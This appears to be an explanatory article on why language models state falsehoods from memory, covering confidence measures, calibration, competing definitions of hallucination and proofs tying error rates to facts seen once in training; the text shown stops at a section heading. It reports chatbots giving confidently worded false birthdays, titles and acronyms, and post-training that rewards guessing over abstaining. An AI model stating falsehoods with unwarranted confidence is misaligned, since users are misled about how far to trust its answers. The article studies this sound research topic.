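# Hallucination without a source text: why language models state falsehoods from memory

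## How a language model answers from memory

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When people ask it factual questions, some of its answers are false but read just like the true ones. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, a term that also covers cases where a model misreports a document it was given. Without a document, the model has to answer from what it retained from training, and there is no source text to check the answer against.

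In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. The prompt, given on 11 May 2025, included the instruction, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Three attempts produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Even a reader who doesn't know his birthday can tell that at least two are wrong, because the three dates differ.

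The same researchers asked three other chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three titles with three different years, none of them right. Later models make the same kind of error. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The models answered with a statistical bandwidth, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme, all wrong. These questions are closed-book, meaning the model has to answer without a document, search engine or other tool. None of the models abstained (declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know").

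### Pretraining, post-training and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why asking the same question three times can produce three different dates. A program can instead take the most probable token at every step, which usually gives the same answer each time but doesn't show how probable the alternatives were. Neither method checks whether the answer is true.

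The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the text of a very large corpus. The result is called a base model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a later model from the same company. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a pretraining corpus contains only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, and large models rarely misspell. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn that a birthday consists of a day and a month without learning which ones. Kalai and colleagues used this contrast in a proof about rare facts.

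Post-training is all the training a developer does after producing the base model. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that people or an automatic grader score highly. These stages turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and developers also use them to reduce falsehoods. DeepSeek-V3 had been through both kinds of post-training before it produced Kalai's three birthdays, so the failure came from a finished assistant rather than a base model.

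### What it means to hold a fact in parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for grammar, arithmetic and geography, and nothing in them resembles a row in a table with Kalai's name in one column and a date in the next. When researchers say that a model holds a fact in its parameters, they usually mean that it ranks the right continuation high when given only the question, which they can test without looking inside the model. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an early systematic test of this sort. The experimenters turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and checked where the model ranked the correct word. In this sense, a model can hold a fact more or less strongly, since the right word may rank first or fifth, and rephrasing the question may change its rank.

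Information stored this way is called parametric memory. A program can also fetch text from outside the model and place it in the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), an influential early paper on combining the two, lists as advantages of outside text that people can revise it, extend it and inspect what the model drew on. Parametric memory is harder to inspect and to edit safely, as *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes in its survey of memory mechanisms.

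Answering from memory saves computation when the model is used. In a small experiment in *Engram Injection* (2026), a prompt containing 140 facts ran to 2,442 tokens per question, while a model with those facts trained into an add-on set of parameters needed 6. But recall from those parameters was perfect only up to 20 facts, and fell to 0.88 at 60 facts and 0.39 at 150. The add-on was small and the training budget fixed, so these figures don't show how many facts a full-sized model can hold. Recall dropped before the model's handling of general text consistently got worse, so the model could still write fluently while failing to recall facts.

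Answering from a supplied document is a different task. The answer, or the material for it, is in the prompt, and anyone can compare the output with the text. A search tool adds a step in which the model first has to find such a text. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models separately on questions from memory, questions with a search tool and long answers based on a supplied document. Four of the models show how loosely these abilities hang together:

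| Model | From memory | With search | From a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% |

GPT o3 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash by 26 points when they answer from memory but loses by 34 when they must stick to a document. Comparing one model's scores across columns is riskier, because each column uses different questions. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that a set of open models had found difficult, so the gap between memory and search scores doesn't cleanly measure how much search helps. The percentages also count only correct answers, so a low memory score may come from many false answers or many abstentions.

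Memory still matters when a model can search. The system has to decide whether to search at all, and what to do when the results conflict with the answer the model would have given from memory. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that both decisions need a usable signal of the model's uncertainty.

### Three senses of "confident"

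Researchers use "confident" for at least three different measurements, and DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about the birthday count as confident on only some of them.

*Token confidence* is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so researchers often take the geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product for an answer of m tokens. The score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

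*Sampling confidence* is the share of repeated attempts that agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured the largest group's share. Yona and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the answer being checked.

*Confidence in wording* is how sure the answer sounds. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) calls this decisiveness and judges it by hedges such as "possibly" or "for sure". A stated figure, as in "I am 90% sure", also counts, since it is part of what the model writes. From here on, a confident error means a false statement with no sign of doubt in its wording.

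Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with probability 0.35 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.25. Every sample gives the same answer, even though no single string has even half the probability.

For a birthday, averaging over tokens can make a guess look more probable than it is. A model that has learned only the format might spread its probability evenly over 31 days and 12 months. The answer "15-06" then has a probability of 1/31 for the day, about 1 for the hyphen and 1/12 for the month, or 1/372 overall, so repeated samples will rarely agree. The predictable hyphen raises the geometric mean of the three token probabilities to about 0.14, some fifty times the chance of drawing that date. The wording of "15-06" also expresses no doubt, partly because the prompt asked for a bare date and so left abstention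 as the only way to express uncertainty. Conversely, a model may hedge by writing "I think he was born in 1961" about Barack Obama, yet give 1961 in every sample.

These mismatches are common. Yona and colleagues describe a score for how well wording tracks sampling confidence, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This is a problem for someone reading a single answer, because they can see the wording but not the other two.

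### Calibration and discrimination

One can check whether a numerical confidence score, however it was obtained, is calibrated. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues use, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. A model's confidence is calibrated if 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right, and likewise for other values. To compute expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

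Base models do surprisingly well by this standard. Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampling confidence on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, and found nearly all the base models well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. They propose that this is because pretraining tends to find simple ways to improve predictions of the training text, and correcting miscalibration is one of them. If a model were 70% confident on a batch of questions but right on only 60%, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would improve its predictions. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning and related methods, which optimise for other goals, and many of the post-trained models in the study were overconfident. In one family of models, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations stayed better calibrated than a version further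 trained on preferences between answers, which was clearly miscalibrated.

However, calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and it can be perfect without helping a user judge any one of them. Yona and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its true and false answers get the same score, so nobody could use the score to decide which to believe. The score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

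The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always reports 0.6 produces only ties, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A model gets 1.0 if all its right answers have higher scores than all its wrong ones. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five scores would ruin the calibration but not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

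When Kim and Kang changed the text before the answer, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, for the same answers from the same models. A change of scale could not have caused this, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The new text had changed that ranking, including which answers looked most trustworthy.

From their reading of the literature, Yona and colleagues report that AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the wrong answers to 5% by abstaining on the least confident answers also removed 52% of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still removed about 28%. Real scores may be distributed differently, but where right and wrong answers share the same scores, no threshold can remove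 only the wrong ones.

The three birthdays leave three questions open. The first is what counts as a hallucination. Researchers disagree over whether it is any false answer, only a false answer given without hedging, or any departure from the training data. The second is what causes it. The fact may be missing from the training text, training may reward guessing over abstaining, or the parameters may hold the fact but the question may not trigger its recall. The third is how to measure it. Kalai could check the dates against his own birthday, but for many of the questions people ask these models, nobody has a correct answer ready for comparison.

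## What counts as a hallucination when there is no source text

The word "hallucination" came to language models from tasks that do have a source text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that computer vision researchers had earlier used it in a positive sense, for adding plausible detail to an image. Its use for a failure of text generation began in machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, put hallucinations at the extreme end of what can go wrong in a translation. They studied detached outputs, which have nothing to do with the original, and oscillatory outputs, which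 repeat the same phrase.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, even if that part was true. Their annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems and with each article's opening sentence, written by a journalist. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries contained a hallucination. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, because journalists add background that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

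Three quarters of the BBC opening sentences contained information missing from the source text, but that didn't make them false, so Maynez and colleagues needed two terms. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source text, and *factuality* is agreement with the facts. They presumed the journalists' additions were factual and had annotators check the systems' unfaithful summaries against outside sources such as Wikipedia. Over 90% of the information the systems had added was wrong.

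### Four combinations, and what is left without a source

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and divide it into two types. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination is content the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true.

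Faithfulness and factuality can come apart in both directions. Suppose a careless news item reads: "The Norwegian writer Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. He is the first Norwegian to win it." The second sentence is wrong, since three Norwegians had won before him. A model summarising the item might write any of these:

| Sentence in the summary | Against the news item | Against the world |
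|---|---|---|
| Fosse won the 2023 prize. | Faithful | True |
| Fosse is the first Norwegian to win. | Faithful | False |
| Norwegians had won before Fosse. | Unfaithful (intrinsic) | True |
| Fosse also writes plays. | Unfaithful (extrinsic) | True |
| Haruki Murakami won the 2023 prize. | Unfaithful (intrinsic) | False |
| Fosse was born in Oslo. | Unfaithful (extrinsic) | False |

When the model repeats the news item's mistake about the first Norwegian, it has summarised correctly. Sentences that are true but unfaithful to the source also occur in real data. One system in the BBC study correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination if the passage states that water has a smell.

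Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include true information that its source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are wary of them because readers can't verify them from the source.

If we remove the news item and ask the model who won the prize, its answer can't be faithful or unfaithful, because there is no source text to compare it with. Nor can it be an intrinsic hallucination, unless it contradicts the question. Any other answer, including the correct one, is "extrinsic" in the original sense, so the label no longer distinguishes one answer from another. We can still judge whether the answer is true and how sure it sounds.

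Researchers also kept the older terms but gave them new meanings. Yona and colleagues use "extrinsic hallucination" for output that is false about the real world, while *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output inconsistent with the model's training data. Two papers reporting rates of extrinsic hallucination can therefore be counting different things.

### The world, the training data or a declared reference

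When there is no source text, the obvious alternative is to check a model's output against facts about the world. Ji and colleagues noticed in 2022 that work on question answering already treated world knowledge as the source. By this standard, any false statement is a hallucination. Users care about whether a statement is true, but judging that requires an authority outside the model, and Bang and colleagues point out that such an authority can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. The standard also groups very different failures together.

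Bang and colleagues would rather judge the model against its training data and the prompt. They imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. The right answer was Paris, but they don't count the error as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels, they do count the answer as a hallucination.

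They separate the two because the remedies differ. A model that abstains when it lacks knowledge will hallucinate less without knowing any more, whereas giving it newer text will correct an outdated answer. But outsiders can rarely check a statement against the training data, as the distinction requires, because developers of leading models seldom publish it. To build a benchmark, Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia, and to invent things that no training text could mention.

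It is also unclear what "consistent with the training data" requires. In the bookstore case, a lack of support is enough to make an output a hallucination. If so, a model that correctly guessed Adam Kalai's birthday without ever having seen it would be hallucinating, even though its answer was true. Ji and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training data, because the address isn't in the source text. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the same output would not be a hallucination if there were no document in the prompt.

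Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, don't choose between these standards. They propose that whoever uses the word should declare one. They start from a model that has read a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination, and a researcher on general question answering might not. To settle such cases, an evaluator has to specify the following:

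- A *reference world model* W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states of the world, H the set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R a set of rules restricting which pairs of state and history are admissible. In practice W can be a document, a database, a game or a knowledge base.
- A *view function* V(W, x), which gives the part of W that the model can see for an input x.
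- A *conflict policy* P, which decides between sources that disagree, for example "the document overrides general knowledge".
- A *truth function* T, which uses W and P to label each claim c as true, false or unknown.

Let C(y) be the set of separate factual claims in an output y. Then y hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if

there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false.

An output is a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, and claims whose truth is unknown don't count. Liu and colleagues apply this to a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize, where the model's answer is that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. W consists of the relevant facts from authoritative sources such as the Nobel announcements, V is empty because the model is given none of them, and P puts real-world facts above the model's memory. The claim about Murakami's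 themes is true, but the claim that he won is false, so the output is a hallucination. In the Holmes case, the reply is a hallucination if the passage has priority, but not if the real world does.

The three standards classify ordinary errors differently, such as the outdated Olympics answer, the old myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and an invented citation like the dissertation titles that chatbots made up for Kalai.

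| Error | Judged by the world | Judged by the training data | Judged by a declared reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Depends on the date of the reference |
| Repeated myth | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Depends on whether the reference rejects the myth |
| Invented citation | Hallucination | Hallucination | Depends on whether the reference counts as complete |

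The myth is hard to judge against the training data because many web pages repeat it and many others debunk it. Bang and colleagues don't count content as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. With a corpus the size of the web, that exemption covers a great many falsehoods. It makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the model invented something or copied it, but a reader who believes the myth is misled either way.

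If the declared reference W is a snapshot of Wikipedia that doesn't mention Kalai's dissertation, the truth function should return "unknown" for a title the model invents, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination. Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a similar case, where a model gives a fictional country a population of two million and the retrieved document has no figure. To count the invented title as a hallucination, the evaluator needs a rule that the record is complete. Their Nobel example includes such a rule, which stipulates that the official records uniquely determine each year's winners. A library catalogue with a similar rule would work for dissertations, but there may be no such record for a casual remark about a small-town restaurant.

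Liu and colleagues concede most of this. Open-ended questions have no complete reference, so an evaluator must use one that is limited in scope and fixed at a certain date, and the result measures agreement with that reference rather than truth. The choice of conflict policy can also be subjective. Their framework doesn't remove these choices, but it requires evaluators to state them, which makes it possible to compare hallucination rates. For someone who acts on a chatbot's answer, the standard that matters is still the world, and a declared reference is a practical substitute for it.

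The formula does not fully capture what Liu and colleagues want it to. They would reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong, and exclude cases where the model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound sure. The formula cannot separate these cases because it uses only the claims in the output. When DeepSeek-V3 falsely gave Kalai's birthday as "15-06", the formula would classify the answer the same way in either case.

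### Should a hedged error count?

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had written instead that Kalai's birthday might be 3 July, but that this was a guess. The date would still be wrong, but Yona and colleagues argue that the answer would not be a hallucination, because a suitably hedged error is a hypothesis that the reader can consider and check. They draw a comparison with a doctor, whose patients trust her because she distinguishes firm diagnoses from suspicions, not because she knows everything.

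Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the same restriction for two reasons. First, definitions often require a hallucination to be plausible, but current models are so fluent that this requirement excludes almost nothing they write. Second, a wrong answer stated with confidence is more dangerous because nothing in it prompts the reader to check. By "confident" they mean confidently worded. They found the restriction in only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited.

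The paper's labelling rule doesn't quite follow its definition. It assigns one label to each question after the model has answered several rewordings of it. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt under at least one rewording, the label is "expressed uncertainty", even when the answer to the original question was wrong and confident. If the model says "I don't know" to the original question and gets a rewording right, the rule as written labels the question a hallucination. The labels describe how a model handles a question in general, so they can be wrong about the single answer a user saw.

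The obvious objection to the restriction is that a developer could make a model begin every answer with "I may be wrong, but", and its hallucination rate would fall to zero while it stated the same falsehoods. Liu and colleagues' framework has a similar loophole. It treats "X is likely true" as a claim about probability, which falls outside the definition unless the model commits to something testable, such as "70% likely".

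Yona and colleagues anticipate this problem. Hedging every answer is as uninformative as giving every answer a confidence of 0.6, so they add a second requirement, *faithful uncertainty*, under which the wording of each answer must match the model's sampling confidence in it. The wording must now be faithful to the model's own state instead of a source text. A model must not hedge if it would name Paris as the capital of France every time, but it must hedge if it produces a different birthday on each attempt. Blanket hedging therefore fails this test on all the questions that the model answers consistently.

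This seems a good answer to the objection, but it concedes that a definition of hallucination isn't enough on its own. A low count of confident errors means little until someone has also checked that the model states without hedging the answers it gives consistently. Faithful uncertainty doesn't make the answers true, either, since a model that confidently gives the same wrong date every time satisfies it. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", but still count them as hallucinations and think only more knowledge can remove them.

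A further, commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a long answer can flag uncertainty about one date or one line of code without hedging the rest. They also don't ask for hedges in creative writing, where invention is the point.

### Lying, confabulation and bullshit

Philosophers have traditionally defined lying as saying something you believe is false with the intention that the listener believe it. A false answer from memory may meet neither condition. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai look much more like having no answer than concealing one. Showing that a model lied would require evidence that it had the right date and gave a different one to mislead. A false answer alone isn't enough evidence, because a guess could have the same wording.

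The term "hallucination" has its own problems. In psychology it means a perception without a stimulus, but a language model answering a question from memory isn't perceiving anything. Ji and colleagues defend the term on the grounds that hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. This similarity concerns the reader's experience and explains little about what went wrong in the model.

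Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". Clinicians use the word for patients, typically with brain damage, who fill gaps in their memory with false stories without intending to deceive. It fits answers from memory better because it describes an unintentional failure of memory. Kim and colleagues think it is too narrow to replace "hallucination". Its clinical sense implies that the knowledge is missing or out of reach, but models also wrongly answer questions that they can answer correctly when someone rephrases them. Many people likewise answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues call errors of this second kind semantic illusions and keep "hallucination" as the term for both kinds. They also cite a survey of researchers in which about 40% preferred the plainer word "fabrication".

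In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who cares about it enough to hide it. The philosophers distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit, because their makers designed them to write convincing text rather than to describe the world. Whether chatbots also produce hard bullshit depends on whether one can ascribe intentions to them. The philosophers object to "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, this invites people to try to fix the system's perception, even though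 the same process produces its true and false statements.

In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the argument's proponents write that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". Even if the word describes the technology well, it applies to everything a chatbot writes, the correct capital as well as the false birthday, so it doesn't name the failure. The premise that chatbots are indifferent to truth is also weaker for models whose developers used post-training to reward correct answers. Such training doesn't show that a model cares about truth, but it does mean the developers selected for more than convincing prose.

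Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" because they think none of these metaphors improves our understanding of chatbot errors. They draw on a theory in which a metaphor helps us understand one thing by mapping it onto another that we know better. Such a metaphor can fail because the two things aren't similar enough, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the familiar thing is itself unclear. They also ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors altogether. They call the errors "mistakes", and add that these are not bugs, since the software is running as its programmers intended. A system that works by finding general patterns will sometimes be wrong about content that doesn't fit them.

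Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to ban or replace "hallucination" now that the word is so entrenched. They are probably right, and "mistake" also has a drawback, because it covers both hedged guesses and confident falsehoods.

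## Mathematical arguments that models trained on text will state falsehoods

Several researchers have tried to prove that falsehoods follow from the way people train language models, whatever the architecture and however clean the training text. Most of these proofs count any output outside a fixed set of correct ones as a falsehood, and they don't distinguish confident errors from hedged ones.

### From judging statements to writing them

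Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that when errors far outnumber valid statements, a well-calibrated base model that rarely writes errors would also be good at judging. So if nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, the model can't judge well, and a well-calibrated base model will write errors.

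The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into a valid set V and an error set E. It assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real corpora are full of mistakes, but the aim is to show that a model makes errors even when its training text has none. The error rate is the total probability that the base model gives to statements in E.

The judging task, which they call Is-It-Valid, works like a quiz. Half the items are valid statements from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. To turn a language model into a classifier, one looks up the probability it gives to each item and labels the item valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The misclassification rate is the share of items that get the wrong label. The theorem is:

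error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training distribution.

Suppose the training sample omits someone's birthday, and the model has learned only what a date looks like. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects them all. It mislabels all the valid items and none of the errors, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

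The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

The classifier rejects a valid statement when the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training distribution, and hence 15% of the quiz. By the definition of δ, the model gives a total probability of at least 30% − δ to all statements at or below the threshold. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

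### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of text x. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out for calibration, a mismatch leaves an easy way to improve predictions, and the same is true here. If the model gives the statements above the threshold too little probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would lower the cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to this factor has magnitude δ, so if δ isn't zero, training hasn't reached a minimum.

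This argument requires a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment. It also concerns the loss over the whole distribution, whereas developers train on a sample. A model trained repeatedly on a small corpus can overfit it, and then δ need not be small.

A small δ is a weak requirement. The theorem requires only that the model's total probability above one threshold be right, not that its confidence be right at every level. A model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing.

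Some models avoid all errors, and the theorem allows for them through δ. If a model always answers "I don't know" and the training text always gives an answer, δ is 1 and the lower bound falls below zero. A model that only recites its training documents also makes no errors, but it assigns zero probability to true statements missing from those documents, so its δ equals their share of the distribution. Both models are poor at predicting text, the task that pretraining optimises for.

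A second version of the theorem, for questions, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Neither version assumes that the model writes one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues argue that writing this way matters little, since people also produce one word at a time.

The theorem also covers errors on questions whose answers follow a pattern the model can't represent. Older trigram models chose each word based only on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out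 in its thinking, reliably gets the correct answer of 1. Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence of a poor model for the task rather than a missing fact.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

The theorem doesn't determine how high the misclassification rate will be. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* how to estimate the error rate from the training data. They imagine posts about who ate what, where, when and why, such as one about a woman having a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard does well to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that writes such posts by making equally good predictions will mostly describe meals that never happened.

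Their estimate rests on the *missing mass*, the probability that the next example states a fact that hasn't appeared so far. Alan Turing found that a good estimate of the missing mass is the share of examples that are singletons, meaning that their fact appears exactly once. This works because if one example is removed at random from a sample, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when the example was a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore the chance that an example states a fact that none of the others do.

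Suppose a corpus has ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for two local councillors. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements would be about somebody new. Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

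Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate of falsehoods is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, minus two corrections that are small when the corpus is large and possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The singleton rate is the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document. In their setting, the model writes unprompted, each document contains at most one fact, and all the training documents are true. They also assume that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of the training posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, at least about half of the lunches that a calibrated model reports will be false.

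Kalai and colleagues extended this to questions and abstentions. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others. Training can't reveal anything about the answer to a question the sample never answered, so one may imagine drawing that answer only after training has finished. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the possible answers, it will on average be wrong half the time on such a question. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With 99% probability,

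error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

For birthdays m is 364, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.5%. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.5%. That leaves a lower bound of about 18%, minus δ. The bound is much weaker for smaller samples:

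| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

N is the number of training examples about facts of this kind, not the number of tokens or web pages. A corpus of trillions of tokens may contain fewer than a million statements of birthdays, in which case the formula gives only a weak lower bound on the error rate. A model trained on that corpus could still make many errors, but the proof doesn't show that it must. A δ of 10% would also cut the bound at 100 million examples from 18% to 8%.

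Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be raised by much. They describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On the remaining questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million birthday examples and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most about 20%.

This algorithm gets the singletons, the facts it saw once, right because it has memorised them. The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how many facts are missing from the sample, so it doesn't imply that a model will be wrong about facts it saw once. Whether real models retain such facts is a separate empirical question.

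A calibrated base model rarely abstains when asked for a birthday, because it abstains about as often as the writers of its training text did, and people who write about somebody's birthday usually know it. The error rate is based on users asking about people as often as the training text mentions them, and it will be higher if they ask more often about obscure people.

Kalai and Vempala point out that the bound does not apply to some facts. Multiplication follows rules, so a model could learn to get unseen cases right. Articles and books usually appear many times in a corpus, because authors list them on their websites and other people cite them, so the statistics do not force a model to invent references. Chatbots still invent them, as three did when asked about Kalai's dissertation, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one reason.

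### Could a model avoid errors by being miscalibrated?

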